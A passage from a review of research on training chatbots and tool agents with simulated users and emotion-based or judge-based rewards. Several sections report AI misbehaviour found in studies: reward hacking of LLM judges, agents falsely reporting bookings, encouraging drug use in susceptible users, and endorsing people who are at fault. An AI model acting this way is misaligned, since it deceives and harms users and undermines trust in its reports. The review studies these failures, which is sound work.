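Sorting questions by effort doesn't show which answers would help most. To find out, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, removed different kinds of information from bug reports and ran a coding agent on the edited reports. Error messages mattered most. They then trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks all its questions before a separate agent starts on the code.

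Running the coding agent for every rollout would have been too expensive, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the bug gets fixed. An LLM judge scores each set of questions on four points:

- whether the vague report already contains the answers
- whether the questions are generic or repetitive
- whether the full report contains the answers
- how important the requested kind of information is

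The reward is the average of the four scores. A set of questions that fails one check scores zero on that check and all later ones, which stops the model from earning points for questions it could have answered by reading the report.

The coding agent fixed 36.8% of 250 bugs with CLARITI's questions, 35.6% with GPT-5's questions, 22.4% with no questions and 41.6% with the full report. CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three bugs, but it asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. A supervised cold start alone reached 24.2%, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

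Without the check for whether the user could answer, success fell to 24.4%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent by cluttering its context. The evidence for this is weak, since 24.4% is above the result with no questions. The share of answerable questions also fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too small to explain such a large drop in success.

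*SpeakRL* (2025) also uses an LLM judge to reward good clarifying questions, but some tasks allow a more direct measure. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) starts with a detailed description of a photograph and hides up to 15 of its details. The agent asks the simulated user one question per hidden detail and then writes a description for an image generator. Its reward is the share of hidden details that appear in that description, so recovering seven out of ten earns 0.7.

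Training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the agents weren't allowed to ask questions, the trained one recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guessing.

The same researchers tested the agent with 76 people in 456 sessions. Participants looked at a photograph, wrote their own request, and answered questions for as long as they liked. The trained agent produced images closer to the photograph than the untrained one did, after fewer questions and in less time. UserRL's test with five students had no untrained model for comparison. In both tests, though, the participants had the answer in front of them.

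Pranav M R and colleagues also trained an agent with impatient simulated users, who stop answering at an unpredictable point, expecting it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. This training brought no clear advantage, even when the agent was tested with impatient users. It recovered 65.9% of the details, while the agent trained with patient users recovered 69.1% in the same test.

### Sentences that never arrive

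Bao, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) studied this question more systematically in *Not Every User Says It All*. They wanted users who communicate less well but are otherwise the same. Prompting the simulated user to be vague could also change what it wants or how it behaves, so they kept the user unchanged and damaged its messages instead. Each sentence of a reply has a fixed chance of being replaced by the word "inaudible" before the agent reads it. The opening message always arrives complete.

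For example, a customer says they want to return a water bottle, gives the order number and asks for a refund to the original card. The agent receives this message with the order number replaced by "inaudible". The simulated user still has its full message, with no indication that the agent didn't receive the order number.

Here the user has already stated the details and believes the agent knows them, unlike the vague users in UserVille, who don't give the details until the agent asks a suitable question. At a masking rate of 40%, a one-sentence answer to a repeated question is also lost four times in ten.

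Bao and colleagues trained agents with clear users and with masked ones, then tested every agent with both. The tasks came from the retail part of τ²-bench and from ToolWOZ, Lattimer and colleagues' tool-calling version of MultiWOZ. The table shows success rates for agents trained with plain GRPO, starting from Qwen3.5-4B without a cold start.

| Users in training | τ²-bench, clear | τ²-bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, clear | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
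|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Clear | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% masked | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| Mixture of 0, 20% and 40% | 51.0% | 43.1% | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Gradually more masking | 52.9% | 42.2% | 86.5% | 75.4% |

The agent trained with clear users lost 12.7 points on τ²-bench when 40% of the users' sentences were masked. Even an agent trained with the same amount of masking scored two points lower than the clear-trained one when tested with masked users. On ToolWOZ, the two agents scored practically the same. The agent trained on a mixture of clear and masked users did best with masked users on both benchmarks, but its lead over the clear-trained agent was at most about three points, and repeated training runs with identical settings differed by up to six.

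The experiment is too noisy to rule out a modest benefit from training with masked users, and the results for a smaller model with 2 billion parameters are less consistent. On ToolWOZ, the 2B agent trained with clear users scored 63.7% with masked users. In three later runs, 2B agents trained with masked users averaged 72.0%, but those runs used different settings, so the comparison isn't fair. When both kinds of 2B agent started from the same cold start under the later settings, those trained with clear users were ahead again, averaging 67% against 62.5%.

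### Why asking more did not help

Bao and colleagues added a warning to the prompt that the customer's replies might be incomplete. With the warning, the agents asked for missing information five times as often after masked replies. Success with masked users rose by 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell by 1.2 points for the trained one, but both changes were within the noise.

To find out why, they took 150 ToolWOZ conversations at a point where something important appeared to have been lost. They copied each conversation and continued it in several ways:

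| What happened next | Gain in reward, in points |
|---|---|
| The agent received the original reply | 11.0 |
| The agent asked the user once to repeat | 4.5 |
| The agent asked whenever something was masked | 1.3 |
| The agent learned which booking details were missing | 1.5 |

One well-timed request recovered 41% of the loss, while asking every time recovered 12%. Many masked sentences contain nothing the task needs, and each request uses one of a limited number of turns. The 41% figure is probably too high for cases where booking details are missing. An audit found that masking had removed no required booking detail in 39 of the 150 conversations, and that the labels were partly wrong in six more. In the remaining 105, a single request recovered 25% of the loss.

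On τ²-bench, when the trained agent lacked an identifier, such as an order number or postcode, it already asked for it 76% of the time, and it eventually got 94% of the missing identifiers. The identifiers it never got account for only about one point of the 12.7-point loss.

Bao and colleagues suggest that the agents don't know which task requirements are still open. When asked directly, the 4B agents listed 62–65% of the missing booking details as missing, but also 53–58% of the details they had received. A much larger model listed 75% of the missing details and 2% of the received ones. Yet telling the agent which fields were missing barely helped, so it must also have trouble acting on that knowledge. Bao and colleagues also propose STAGPO, an algorithm that assigns credit to individual turns and made training with masked users more useful.

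Training with clear users had the side effect of making a 4B model less likely to wait for confirmation. When the customer's "yes" to a proposed change was masked, the untrained model asked again 74% of the time. After training, it went ahead without an answer 78% of the time. Zhao and colleagues' trained agent had learned to wait for a clear yes, but neither study's reward checks for one. Clear customers nearly always confirm, so an agent loses little by assuming that they did.

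The masking is also unusual because the agent can see where something is missing, which it can't do when a person forgets to mention a constraint.

### Talkative, angry and unclear users

Users can be difficult even when they give the agent all the information it needs. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) simulate four kinds of difficult behaviour in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*. Some users request services that the agent can't provide, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat selection. Some chat about unrelated subjects and complain if the agent ignores them. Some get angry at delays and failures, and others send messages that are extremely short or cut off in the middle. A separate module tracks what the user has said and ensures that every necessary fact comes out before the conversation ends.

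Chatting reduced success the most, by an average of 29% relative to cooperative users across five models and two benchmarks. Angry users made every model apologise more, which used up steps needed for the task. GPT-4.1-mini was fairly robust, though it did noticeably worse when users combined two of the behaviours.

Shim and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on example conversations, without reinforcement learning. When trained only on conversations with cooperative users, the model succeeded 91.6% of the time with such users but 61.2% of the time with users who requested unavailable services. Training on examples of all four difficult behaviours raised its success rate with users who requested unavailable services to 85.7%, and its average across all five kinds of user from 78.8% to 86.9%.

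So practice with difficult users can help, which seems to contradict the results with masked and impatient users. One difference is that the difficult users always provide what the agent needs, and the agent only has to cope with how they do it. Another is that this agent learned from examples of successful conversations, which show how to decline a request politely and carry on, whereas an agent trained with GRPO has to discover this for itself. No experiment has tested the two explanations separately. The test users also behaved in the same four ways as the training users, so it's unclear whether the agent would cope better with other kinds of difficulty.

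These behaviours may also become less challenging as models improve. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) tested them on newer models. In τ-bench retail, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 59% of tasks with an ordinary simulated user and between 54% and 62% with the four difficult ones, although requests for unavailable services still greatly reduced its success on MultiWOZ. The researchers then searched for conversational tactics that would make each model fail without changing the user's goal, such as holding back a constraint until late in the conversation. These reduced Gemini's success in retail to 38%. Tactics found against two smaller models had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, but tactics found against GPT-5.6 Sol itself did. The study didn't train any agents, but if weaknesses are this specific to each model,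 a fixed set of difficult users would probably miss many of them in training as well.

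## The simulated user's emotion as a reward

Shim and colleagues' angry users made agents apologise more often, but no agent earned a reward for calming them down. In some conversations, calming the user is the whole task. Someone who has just quarrelled with a colleague may want comfort or advice, and whether they got it can't be checked against a database. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the simulated user's mood as the reward. The system, from the Chinese company Tencent, appeared in July 2025, two months before UserRL.

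### A mood between 0 and 100

RLVER takes its simulated users from SAGE, a simulator that *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma et al., 2025) introduced to test models that had already been trained. Each user has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and one of eight intentions that it must not reveal. For example, a user may want practical advice, help reflecting on their own behaviour, someone to listen, or someone to agree that they did nothing wrong. The background story also specifies which kinds of reply will please or annoy the user.

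The user's mood is a score from 0 to 100. After each message from the agent, the language model that plays the user writes an analysis of what the agent meant, whether the message suits the hidden intention, and what the user thinks and feels about it. At the end of the analysis, the model raises or lowers the score by up to 10 points. It then writes the user's reply in a tone that fits the new score. At 100 the user says thank you and goodbye, and at a very low score the user breaks off the conversation. In RLVER, the reward for the whole rollout is the final score divided by 100.

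Zhang, Ma and colleagues show how four models answered the same opening message. In it, a user with a score of 40 says they have been going to a lot of events but something always feels missing.

- GPT-4o sympathised briefly and asked which piece was missing. The score rose to 50.
- OpenAI's o3 listed four kinds of "gap" with exercises to close them. The score rose to 45, and the user began to talk about a blind date that had gone badly.
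- DeepSeek-R1 suggested paying attention to the moments that make the heart race. The score fell to 35, and the user asked for more than "surface-level stuff".
- Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the feeling to a missing link in its own knowledge base. The score fell to 30, and the user asked whether it really understood the loneliness of coming home to an empty house.

If these were four rollouts in one GRPO group and ended here, their rewards would be 0.50, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.30, and their advantages about +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. A pass-or-fail reward for reaching 100 would give all four a 0, and the agent would learn nothing from them. This difference probably helps explain why RLVER could train a weak model without a cold start.

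### What "verifiable" means here

Wang and colleagues call this reward verifiable and the score deterministic. τ-bench has a database to check against, but a simulated user has no feelings beyond what the language model writes, so the score can't be compared with anything. A researcher can only read the analysis and judge whether it fits the character.

To check the simulator's mood changes, Zhang, Ma and colleagues gave four people 100 moments from conversations, with the same background information the simulator had, and asked whether the user's mood should go up or down. Their answers matched the simulator's 85.3% of the time on average, and one another's 78.5% of the time. The simulated mood changes are therefore plausible. But the test covered only the direction of each change, while the reward also depends on its size, and the annotators were judging a fictional character's feelings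 rather than reporting their own.

Their other evidence is weaker. The mood scores correlated at 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire on which counselling clients rate how well their counsellor understands and respects them. However, the language model DeepSeek-V3 played the user, wrote the user's thoughts and then filled in the questionnaire based on those thoughts, so the correlation mostly shows that DeepSeek-V3 is consistent with itself.

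The scores also depend on which model plays the user. The tested models averaged 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 as the user and 64.8 with GPT-4o, partly because GPT-4o gave credit for stock phrases such as "Everything will be fine!" The ranking of the ten models changed little, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between simulators. That is good enough for a leaderboard, but training needs finer distinctions because GRPO magnifies small differences within a group. If four replies were equally good and the simulator happened to give one of them five points more, GRPO would reinforce that reply as strongly as if it were the only success among the four.

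*EIBench* (2026), a later benchmark for handling other people's emotions, makes the scoring less arbitrary. Its simulator must first choose a small, medium or large change, each with a written definition, and is instructed not to shift the score much for a single nice line. This makes the score easier to audit, though it still depends on a language model's judgment.

### Training without example conversations

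Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with no special training in emotional support, on 500 scenarios with DeepSeek-V3 as the user. They compared PPO with GRPO, using four conversations per scenario for GRPO. With each algorithm, they trained the agent both with and without a thinking step, which required it to write out its reasoning before every reply or receive a reward of 0.

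The table shows results on 100 new scenarios, along with the score in everyday chat, which was not part of training.

| Agent | Final mood | Reached 100 | Ended below 10 | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO, thinking | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO, thinking | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
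| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 79.9 | 51% | 4% | 80.9 |

The best 7B agent nearly matched GPT-4o in emotional support but remained far behind it in everyday chat. Much of what it learned was therefore specific to the training task.

The thinking step helped with both algorithms, but part of the benefit may come from the prompts, because the prompt without thinking also told the agent to be brief and casual. It is unclear which algorithm is better. PPO with thinking scored highest on the main test, but on 30 test scenarios that Wang and colleagues tracked throughout training, GRPO with thinking peaked at 83.8 and PPO with thinking at 79.7. GRPO was at least steadier, since PPO without thinking collapsed partway through training.

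General abilities changed little. The best agent's score went from 77.8 to 76.6 on a set of 500 maths problems, from 26.7 to 28.0 on programming, and from 70.4 to 68.6 on following precise instructions. None of these tests measures whether an agent will tell people something they don't want to hear.

### Harder users, worse learning

Wang and colleagues also built a more demanding simulated user. The standard user may cheer up after general encouragement, even if the agent has missed the hidden intention. The demanding user's mood improves only when the agent addresses that intention, and this user gives fewer clues to it. When both versions reacted to the same replies, the standard user's mood rose after 52.4% of them and the demanding user's after 33.1%.

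The table shows agents trained with PPO against each version and then tested with both.

| User in training | Thinking step | Standard test | Demanding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Standard | Yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Demanding | No | 19.8 | 25.9 |
| Demanding | Yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |

Agents trained with demanding users did worse, even when tested with demanding users. Without the thinking step, such an agent hardly improved on the untrained model's 13.3. Wang and colleagues suggest that a strict and reserved user gives a weak agent too little feedback to discover what works. Agents trained with masked or impatient users also gained little from practising with them, but they did learn the task.

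The result doesn't imply that difficult users are useless, because the same user can be too hard for an agent early on and instructive later. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, adjusted the difficulty during training. Their simulated users come in 24 versions, which differ in how readily they open up, how strongly they express bad feelings and how far they trust the agent. For each version, the program tracks the share $p$ of conversations that end above a set mood and gives the version a priority of

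$$B = \max\big(0,\ 1 - 2\,|p - \tfrac{1}{2}|\big)$$

A version's priority is 1 if the agent succeeds with it half the time, and 0 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. The program adds a bonus for versions it has rarely tried, and it still samples every version occasionally in case the agent has improved.

With this schedule, Qwen3-8B's score on the SAGE test rose from 53.9 to 79.2, compared with 72.0 when the same number of conversations was spread evenly. Wei and colleagues kept the simulator frozen. If it had learned alongside the agent, rewards might have risen only because the simulated users had become easier to please.

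### When the actor is also the judge

DeepSeek-V3 played the users and scored the replies in both RLVER's training and its main tests. The agent may therefore have learned to write replies that DeepSeek-V3 scores highly, which would raise its test scores even if the replies were no more empathetic.

A model can learn the preferences of the one judge that scores it. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained a model to write human-like dialogue, with a small Qwen model as the judge. The model learned to raise its score with very long replies, needless reassurance and word-for-word repetition. These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was not used in training.

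Wang and colleagues reply that no single kind of flattery should please every simulated user, because their 500 scenarios cover many characters and eight hidden intentions. They add that the agents didn't simply write more. With GRPO, the agent with the thinking step scored higher than the one without it, despite writing less for most of training. The agents could still have learned subtler tricks than writing more.

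Testing with other judges is more informative. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added scoring criteria to RLVER that change from turn to turn, since a user may need comfort at first and advice later. The resulting agents did better than plain RLVER on three benchmarks and with three independent LLM judges. The paper warns that such a reward can make an agent more persuasive as well as more supportive, and recommends monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance. *EIBench* and *Echo-N1* (2025) also take their rewards only from language models. *Echo-N1* trains separate judges for empathy and human-like style.

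Even a perfect measure of the user's mood could reward the wrong behaviour. In one of RLVER's published conversations, a user complains that their boss dismissed their idea in a meeting as lacking depth. The user's hidden intention is to receive praise. The trained agent praises their courage and professional judgment and calls their actions leadership. It never asks what the idea was, so it has no basis for judging whether the boss's criticism was fair.

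### Learning to manipulate the susceptible

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, eight months before RLVER, that rewarding a model for user approval can go badly wrong. They trained Llama-3-8B, by now an old and small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A language model played the user and gave the ratings after one or two turns.

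They wrote four scenarios in which bad behaviour could earn approval:

- A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and likes to hear encouragement.
- A user asks the agent to book a trip, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and will be in a better mood later if they do.
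- A user asks about politics in a way that reveals their own opinion.

At first, the model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. But within a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use, reported bookings it hadn't made, played down risks and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

In the therapy scenario, Williams and colleagues then made most users reward good advice. The other 2% still rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The agent learned to give those users harmful encouragement and to behave properly with everyone else. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups. An average over all users would hardly reveal the problem.

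Two remedies largely failed. The first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when they made up 75% of it, the harmful behaviour remained, while the model's scores on standard safety tests improved. The second used GPT-4o-mini to read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the agent stopped lying and instead talked users out of their trips, for example by bringing up bad weather, and the filter missed this subtler behaviour.

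A thinking step might not help either. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as for the user's own good. Unlike RLVER's agents, however, that model had not practised reasoning during training.

Williams and colleagues concede that the third scenario is unrealistic and that they had no real users. They argue that their result holds even if only a very small minority of people behave like these users. But their simulators show only what an agent learns if such people exist and rate it as the simulated users do.

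A few months later, a rough real-world counterpart appeared in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the product's GPT-4o model, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version pleased users by validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened its primary reward signal. OpenAI defended the ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to give more to long-term satisfaction. Because the update combined several changes, the episode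 can't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

### Agreeing with people who are in the wrong

RLVER's agents have less chance to single out susceptible users, because they can't see what a user wants. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (November 2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested what the agents learn instead. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in RLVER's environment, using a newer Qwen model as the simulator, and varied the share of users who privately want validation. In the original mix this share is 24.6%, which equals the combined share of users who want to hear that they weren't at fault and users who want praise, so it probably includes both groups.

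The researchers then gave the agents 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged half of the writers to be in the wrong. An agent "endorsed" a writer if it told them they weren't in the wrong and didn't name any fault of theirs. Two LLM judges applied this definition, and they agreed closely with two human annotators on 150 replies.

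Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the writers who were at fault. This rate rose by three to four points for every ten percentage points of training users who sought validation, and stayed the same when none did.

The agent might have lost the ability to tell who was at fault, or it might have become readier to endorse anyone. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let $H$ be the share of blameless writers whom the agent endorses and $F$ the share of writers at fault whom it endorses. Then

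$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that the agent distinguishes the two groups better, and a lower $c$ means that it endorses people more readily. The untrained model endorsed 61% and 34%, so its $d'$ was about 0.69 and its $c$ about 0.07. If training raised these shares to 75% and 49%, $d'$ would hardly change, but $c$ would fall to −0.32.

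The trained agents followed this pattern. Raising the share of validation-seeking users from 0% to 50% lowered $c$ by 0.46 according to one judge and 0.69 according to the other, while $d'$ rose slightly. The agents could still tell the two groups apart but endorsed more people in both.

Asking for honesty made little difference. When writers who were at fault asked to be told directly if they were wrong, endorsement still rose by 11 points, compared with 13 points without the request.

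This differs from the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, and Zhang, Xie and colleagues show why. When they told the agent during training what each user wanted, it learned to endorse validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other users who were at fault. When the goal is hidden, the user's first message gives only weak clues to it, so the agent settles on one standard for everyone. RLVER's variety of users may prevent an agent from learning one user's quirks, but the agent still learns what pleases the users as a group. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a more general account, in which optimisation pushes a model towards agreement if agreeable replies earn more reward on average.

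The experiment also bears on the objection that the same model plays the user and scores the conversation. Zhang, Xie and colleagues replaced the mood score with a rating of the whole conversation by a separate model call that saw neither the user's profile nor the mood score. Among writers who were at fault and asked for honesty, the mix with 50% validation-seekers still raised endorsement by 13 points over the mix with none, compared with 17 points under the mood reward. The rater could read the user's pleased replies, so separating the two roles did not remove the incentive to please the user.

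Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy did not detect the change, just as they had largely failed to detect the manipulation in 2024. Five of the six usable models that other groups had released after empathy training were more likely than their base models to endorse writers who were at fault and had asked for honesty. For RLVER's GRPO model, the increase was three to six points. These models also differ from their base models in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, which itself covers mainly one model family and a single reply to each post.

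### Can an agent be warm and honest?

When Zhang, Xie and colleagues penalized unwarranted endorsement, the results varied from one training run to the next. They suggest changing the mix of simulated users instead, for example by adding some who reward the agent for challenging them, but they haven't tested this.

Another option is to keep a high score for pleasing the user from offsetting failures elsewhere. *PERM* (2026) rates empathy with three scores, one of which estimates whether the user would feel understood, and combines them with a harmonic mean. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.25, whereas their ordinary average is 0.63. This keeps flattery from earning a high reward only if flattery lowers one of the scores.

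Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, defend empathy training more broadly. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning models to sound warmer made them less accurate and more sycophantic. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues fine-tuned three models on about 16,000 ordinary chatbot conversations, once with the replies rewritten in a warm tone and once with the original replies. The original replies often did as much damage. Llama-3.1-8B's truthfulness score fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with either version. They conclude that the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions caused the declines, and that models should learn to vary their tone with the task.

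Their own results still suggest that warmth is partly responsible. In a second experiment, they used training questions closer to the tests and compared uniformly warm answers with answers whose tone suited the subject. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, all three models were less honest after the uniformly warm training. Llama scored 0.50 before training, 0.27 after the uniformly warm training and 0.42 after the tone-matched training. In a separate test, the tone-matched version did better than the original but still gave sycophantic answers to more than 90% of the questions.

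These comparisons are about imitating a tone, whereas RLVER trains its agents on a user's approval. The best evidence in defence of emotion rewards for that kind of training comes from the agents that Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained without any validation-seeking users. These agents learned from the same mood score as the others, but they endorsed people who were in the wrong no more often than before training.

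## Trained judges of empathy and human-like speech

In RLVER, one language model both played the user and scored the agent. *Echo-N1*, which the start-up NatureSelect published in late 2025, instead uses two separately trained reward models. One scores a companion chatbot's replies for empathy, and the other scores whether they sound like a person wrote them.

### Why prompted models failed as judges

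The developers first prompted existing models to classify messages as written by a person or a machine. When they used these classifications to reward the chatbot in training, its reward kept rising while its replies became strange. One reply dismissed "secular morality", called the user "the light in my eyes" and ended with "you, you, you". Gemini 2.5 Pro classified it as human with 95% confidence, and its explanation cited the loss of control at the end as a sign of real emotion.

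The developers collected such replies into a set of hard examples and tested the judges on both this set and ordinary messages. The table shows the accuracy of these judges and of the two that the developers then trained.

| Judge of human-likeness | Ordinary test | Hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained, sees only the reply | 90.8% | 90.6% |
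| Trained, sees the conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

If humans wrote half the ordinary messages, the prompted models did about as well on them as random guessing would. Their scores on the hard examples are low partly because the developers chose replies that had already fooled a judge. Newer models may do better.

### Recognising a human reply

For human examples, the developers had pairs of annotators chat with each other over four or five days. Language models supplied the machine examples. The judge is a language model that writes out its reasoning $c$ before its label, and the reward is

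$$r_{\text{human}} = \mathbb{1}\big[p(\text{human}, c \mid x) > p(\text{machine}, c \mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is what the judge sees, either the reply alone or the reply with the conversation before it. The reward is therefore 1 for a verdict of "human" and 0 for "machine".

The training data has three parts. One is isolated messages, which teach the judge what human wording looks like. A judge trained only on these accepts any reply that sounds natural, even if it makes no sense in the conversation. To teach the judge to consider the context, the developers also took human conversations and replaced the final reply with one from a language model.

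The third part involved swapping the last user messages of two conversations and leaving the replies in place. Suppose one user writes that their cat is ill and another that they got a job, and the reply to the second is "Drinks tonight!" After the swap, that reply follows the news about the cat. The wording is still human, so the judge can't rely on familiar phrases and has to notice that the reply doesn't fit.

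The judge that sees only the reply did far better on the hard examples, but a chatbot trained with it learned to write natural-sounding sentences that didn't follow the logic of the conversation. The developers therefore used the judge that sees the conversation, although it recognised the hard examples no better than Claude did. Each judge catches problems that the other misses, so requiring both to approve a reply might have worked better, but the developers don't report trying this.

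### What does this user need?

Empathy is harder to judge because the best reply depends on the person and the moment. Someone who says they like enthusiastic replies may want calm, practical help when stressed. The empathy judge therefore infers the user's current needs from the conversation, then decides which of two replies meets them better.

In one published example, a user preparing for an entrance exam says all the memorising is breaking them down. One reply sympathises and asks whether they are still memorising. The other calls the memorising torture and offers to find some instrumental music. The judge scores the first reply 3 and the second 5, with the explanation that the user wants someone to acknowledge the pain and that the question about memorising returns their attention to the task. This reading is plausible, but it is a lot to infer from one sentence, and some people might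 find "torture" overdone.

To create training pairs, the developers used a method they call critique and rewrite. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a human conversation, described the user's situation, preferences and sensitivities, and wrote five replies that it rated from 1 to 5. The conversation's original annotator checked the result. Gemini then improved the weaker replies until it had a "golden" one, which the developers paired with lower-rated replies. They didn't have Gemini revise replies rated 4 or 5 because its revisions often made them worse.

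The developers didn't ask annotators to rate replies from scratch, because people tend to choose what they would like to hear themselves. The standard for empathy therefore comes mainly from Gemini, although the annotators' checks give people some influence.

When the chatbot is in training, the judge compares its reply $y$ with a fixed reference reply $y_{\text{ref}}$ to the same conversation $h$:

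$$r_{\text{empathy}} = \mathbb{1}\big[p(y \text{ is ideal} \mid h) > p(y_{\text{ref}} \text{ is ideal} \mid h)\big]$$

The references are replies that Gemini had rated 3, meaning they had the right intention but clear flaws. The chatbot would rarely beat perfect references, so most groups would probably contain no contrast between wins and losses. The developers also removed conversations in which the chatbot already beat the reference consistently, because those would lack contrast too.

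### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

The developers trained the empathy judge in two stages. They gave Qwen3-8B a cold start of one pass through example judgments, then trained it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. This small judge produced many reasoned verdicts, and the developers kept only those with the right answer and sound logic. After some human review and correction, they used these verdicts as the cold start for Qwen3-32B, which they then also trained with DAPO. The filtering gave the large model better examples than the small one typically produced.

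In both stages, the judge's reward during reinforcement learning is a product:

$$R = q \cdot v$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $q$ is a score from 0 to 1 for the reasoning. It depends on how many of the key steps the reasoning includes and whether it follows the required format. (The published formula uses the same symbol for $v$ as for the chatbot's empathy reward, but here it must refer to the judge's own verdict.)

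A sum, $q + v$, would treat reasoning and correctness as interchangeable. Suppose the judge makes four attempts at the same comparison. The table shows each attempt's advantage under three possible rewards.

| Attempt | $v$ alone | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, $q = 0.9$ | +1.00 | +1.39 | +1.69 |
| Right, $q = 0.2$ | +1.00 | +0.25 | −0.20 |
| Wrong, $q = 0.9$ | −1.00 | −0.25 | −0.74 |
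| Wrong, $q = 0.2$ | −1.00 | −1.39 | −0.74 |

With the product, a lucky guess with poor reasoning becomes slightly less likely, and polished reasoning gets no reward if the verdict is wrong. The product differs most from a sum when all the attempts are wrong. A sum would then reinforce the most polished argument for the wrong verdict, while the product gives every attempt 0. When all the attempts are right, the two rewards have the same effect, because adding 1 to every score doesn't change the advantages.

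Without $q$, the judge's training reward quickly levelled off near its maximum and its accuracy on new examples then fell, whereas accuracy kept improving with $q$.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of product on general-purpose judges in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They split human reviewers' explanations into separate points, and their $q$ is higher if the judge lists these points early. When they rewarded only the verdict, the share of human points that the judge found fell from 25.1% to 21.1%. With the product, it rose to 37.2%, but on a separate set of creative-writing examples it rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%.

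When only the verdict was rewarded, the share of the judge's reasons that praised one reply without comparing it with the other also rose, from 18% to 62%. Using the product of the two rewards reduced this share to almost zero. Rewarding only the reasons failed too, because the judge's verdicts stopped following from its reasoning.

### How accurate is the empathy judge?

The developers tested the empathy judge on pairs similar to its training data and on pairs with replies from another model, Kimi K2. The generative judges saw each pair in both orders and had to choose the right reply both times, so they couldn't score well by favouring whichever reply came first. WorldPM-72B is a scalar reward model, which gives each reply a number without writing reasoning, so the order doesn't affect it. The developers fine-tuned it on the same pairs.

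| Judge of empathy | Familiar pairs | Replies from Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 88.8% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 77.7% | 56.6% |
| Trained 8B judge | 83.2% | 53.5% |
| Trained 32B judge | 93.3% | 69.0% |
| WorldPM-72B, fine-tuned | 98.0% | 78.3% |

The trained 32B judge beat Gemini on familiar pairs but was 23 points worse than Gemini on Kimi's replies, which were unfamiliar to it. The second result is probably the better guide to the judge's usefulness, because the chatbot's replies also differ from the judge's training data and change as the chatbot learns. However, Gemini needed a prompt of thousands of tokens to judge well, and using it for every reply would have been too slow and expensive.

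### One reply to a fixed conversation

For conversations that call for empathy, the chatbot's reward is the sum of the two verdicts:

$$R_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{empathy}} + r_{\text{human}}$$

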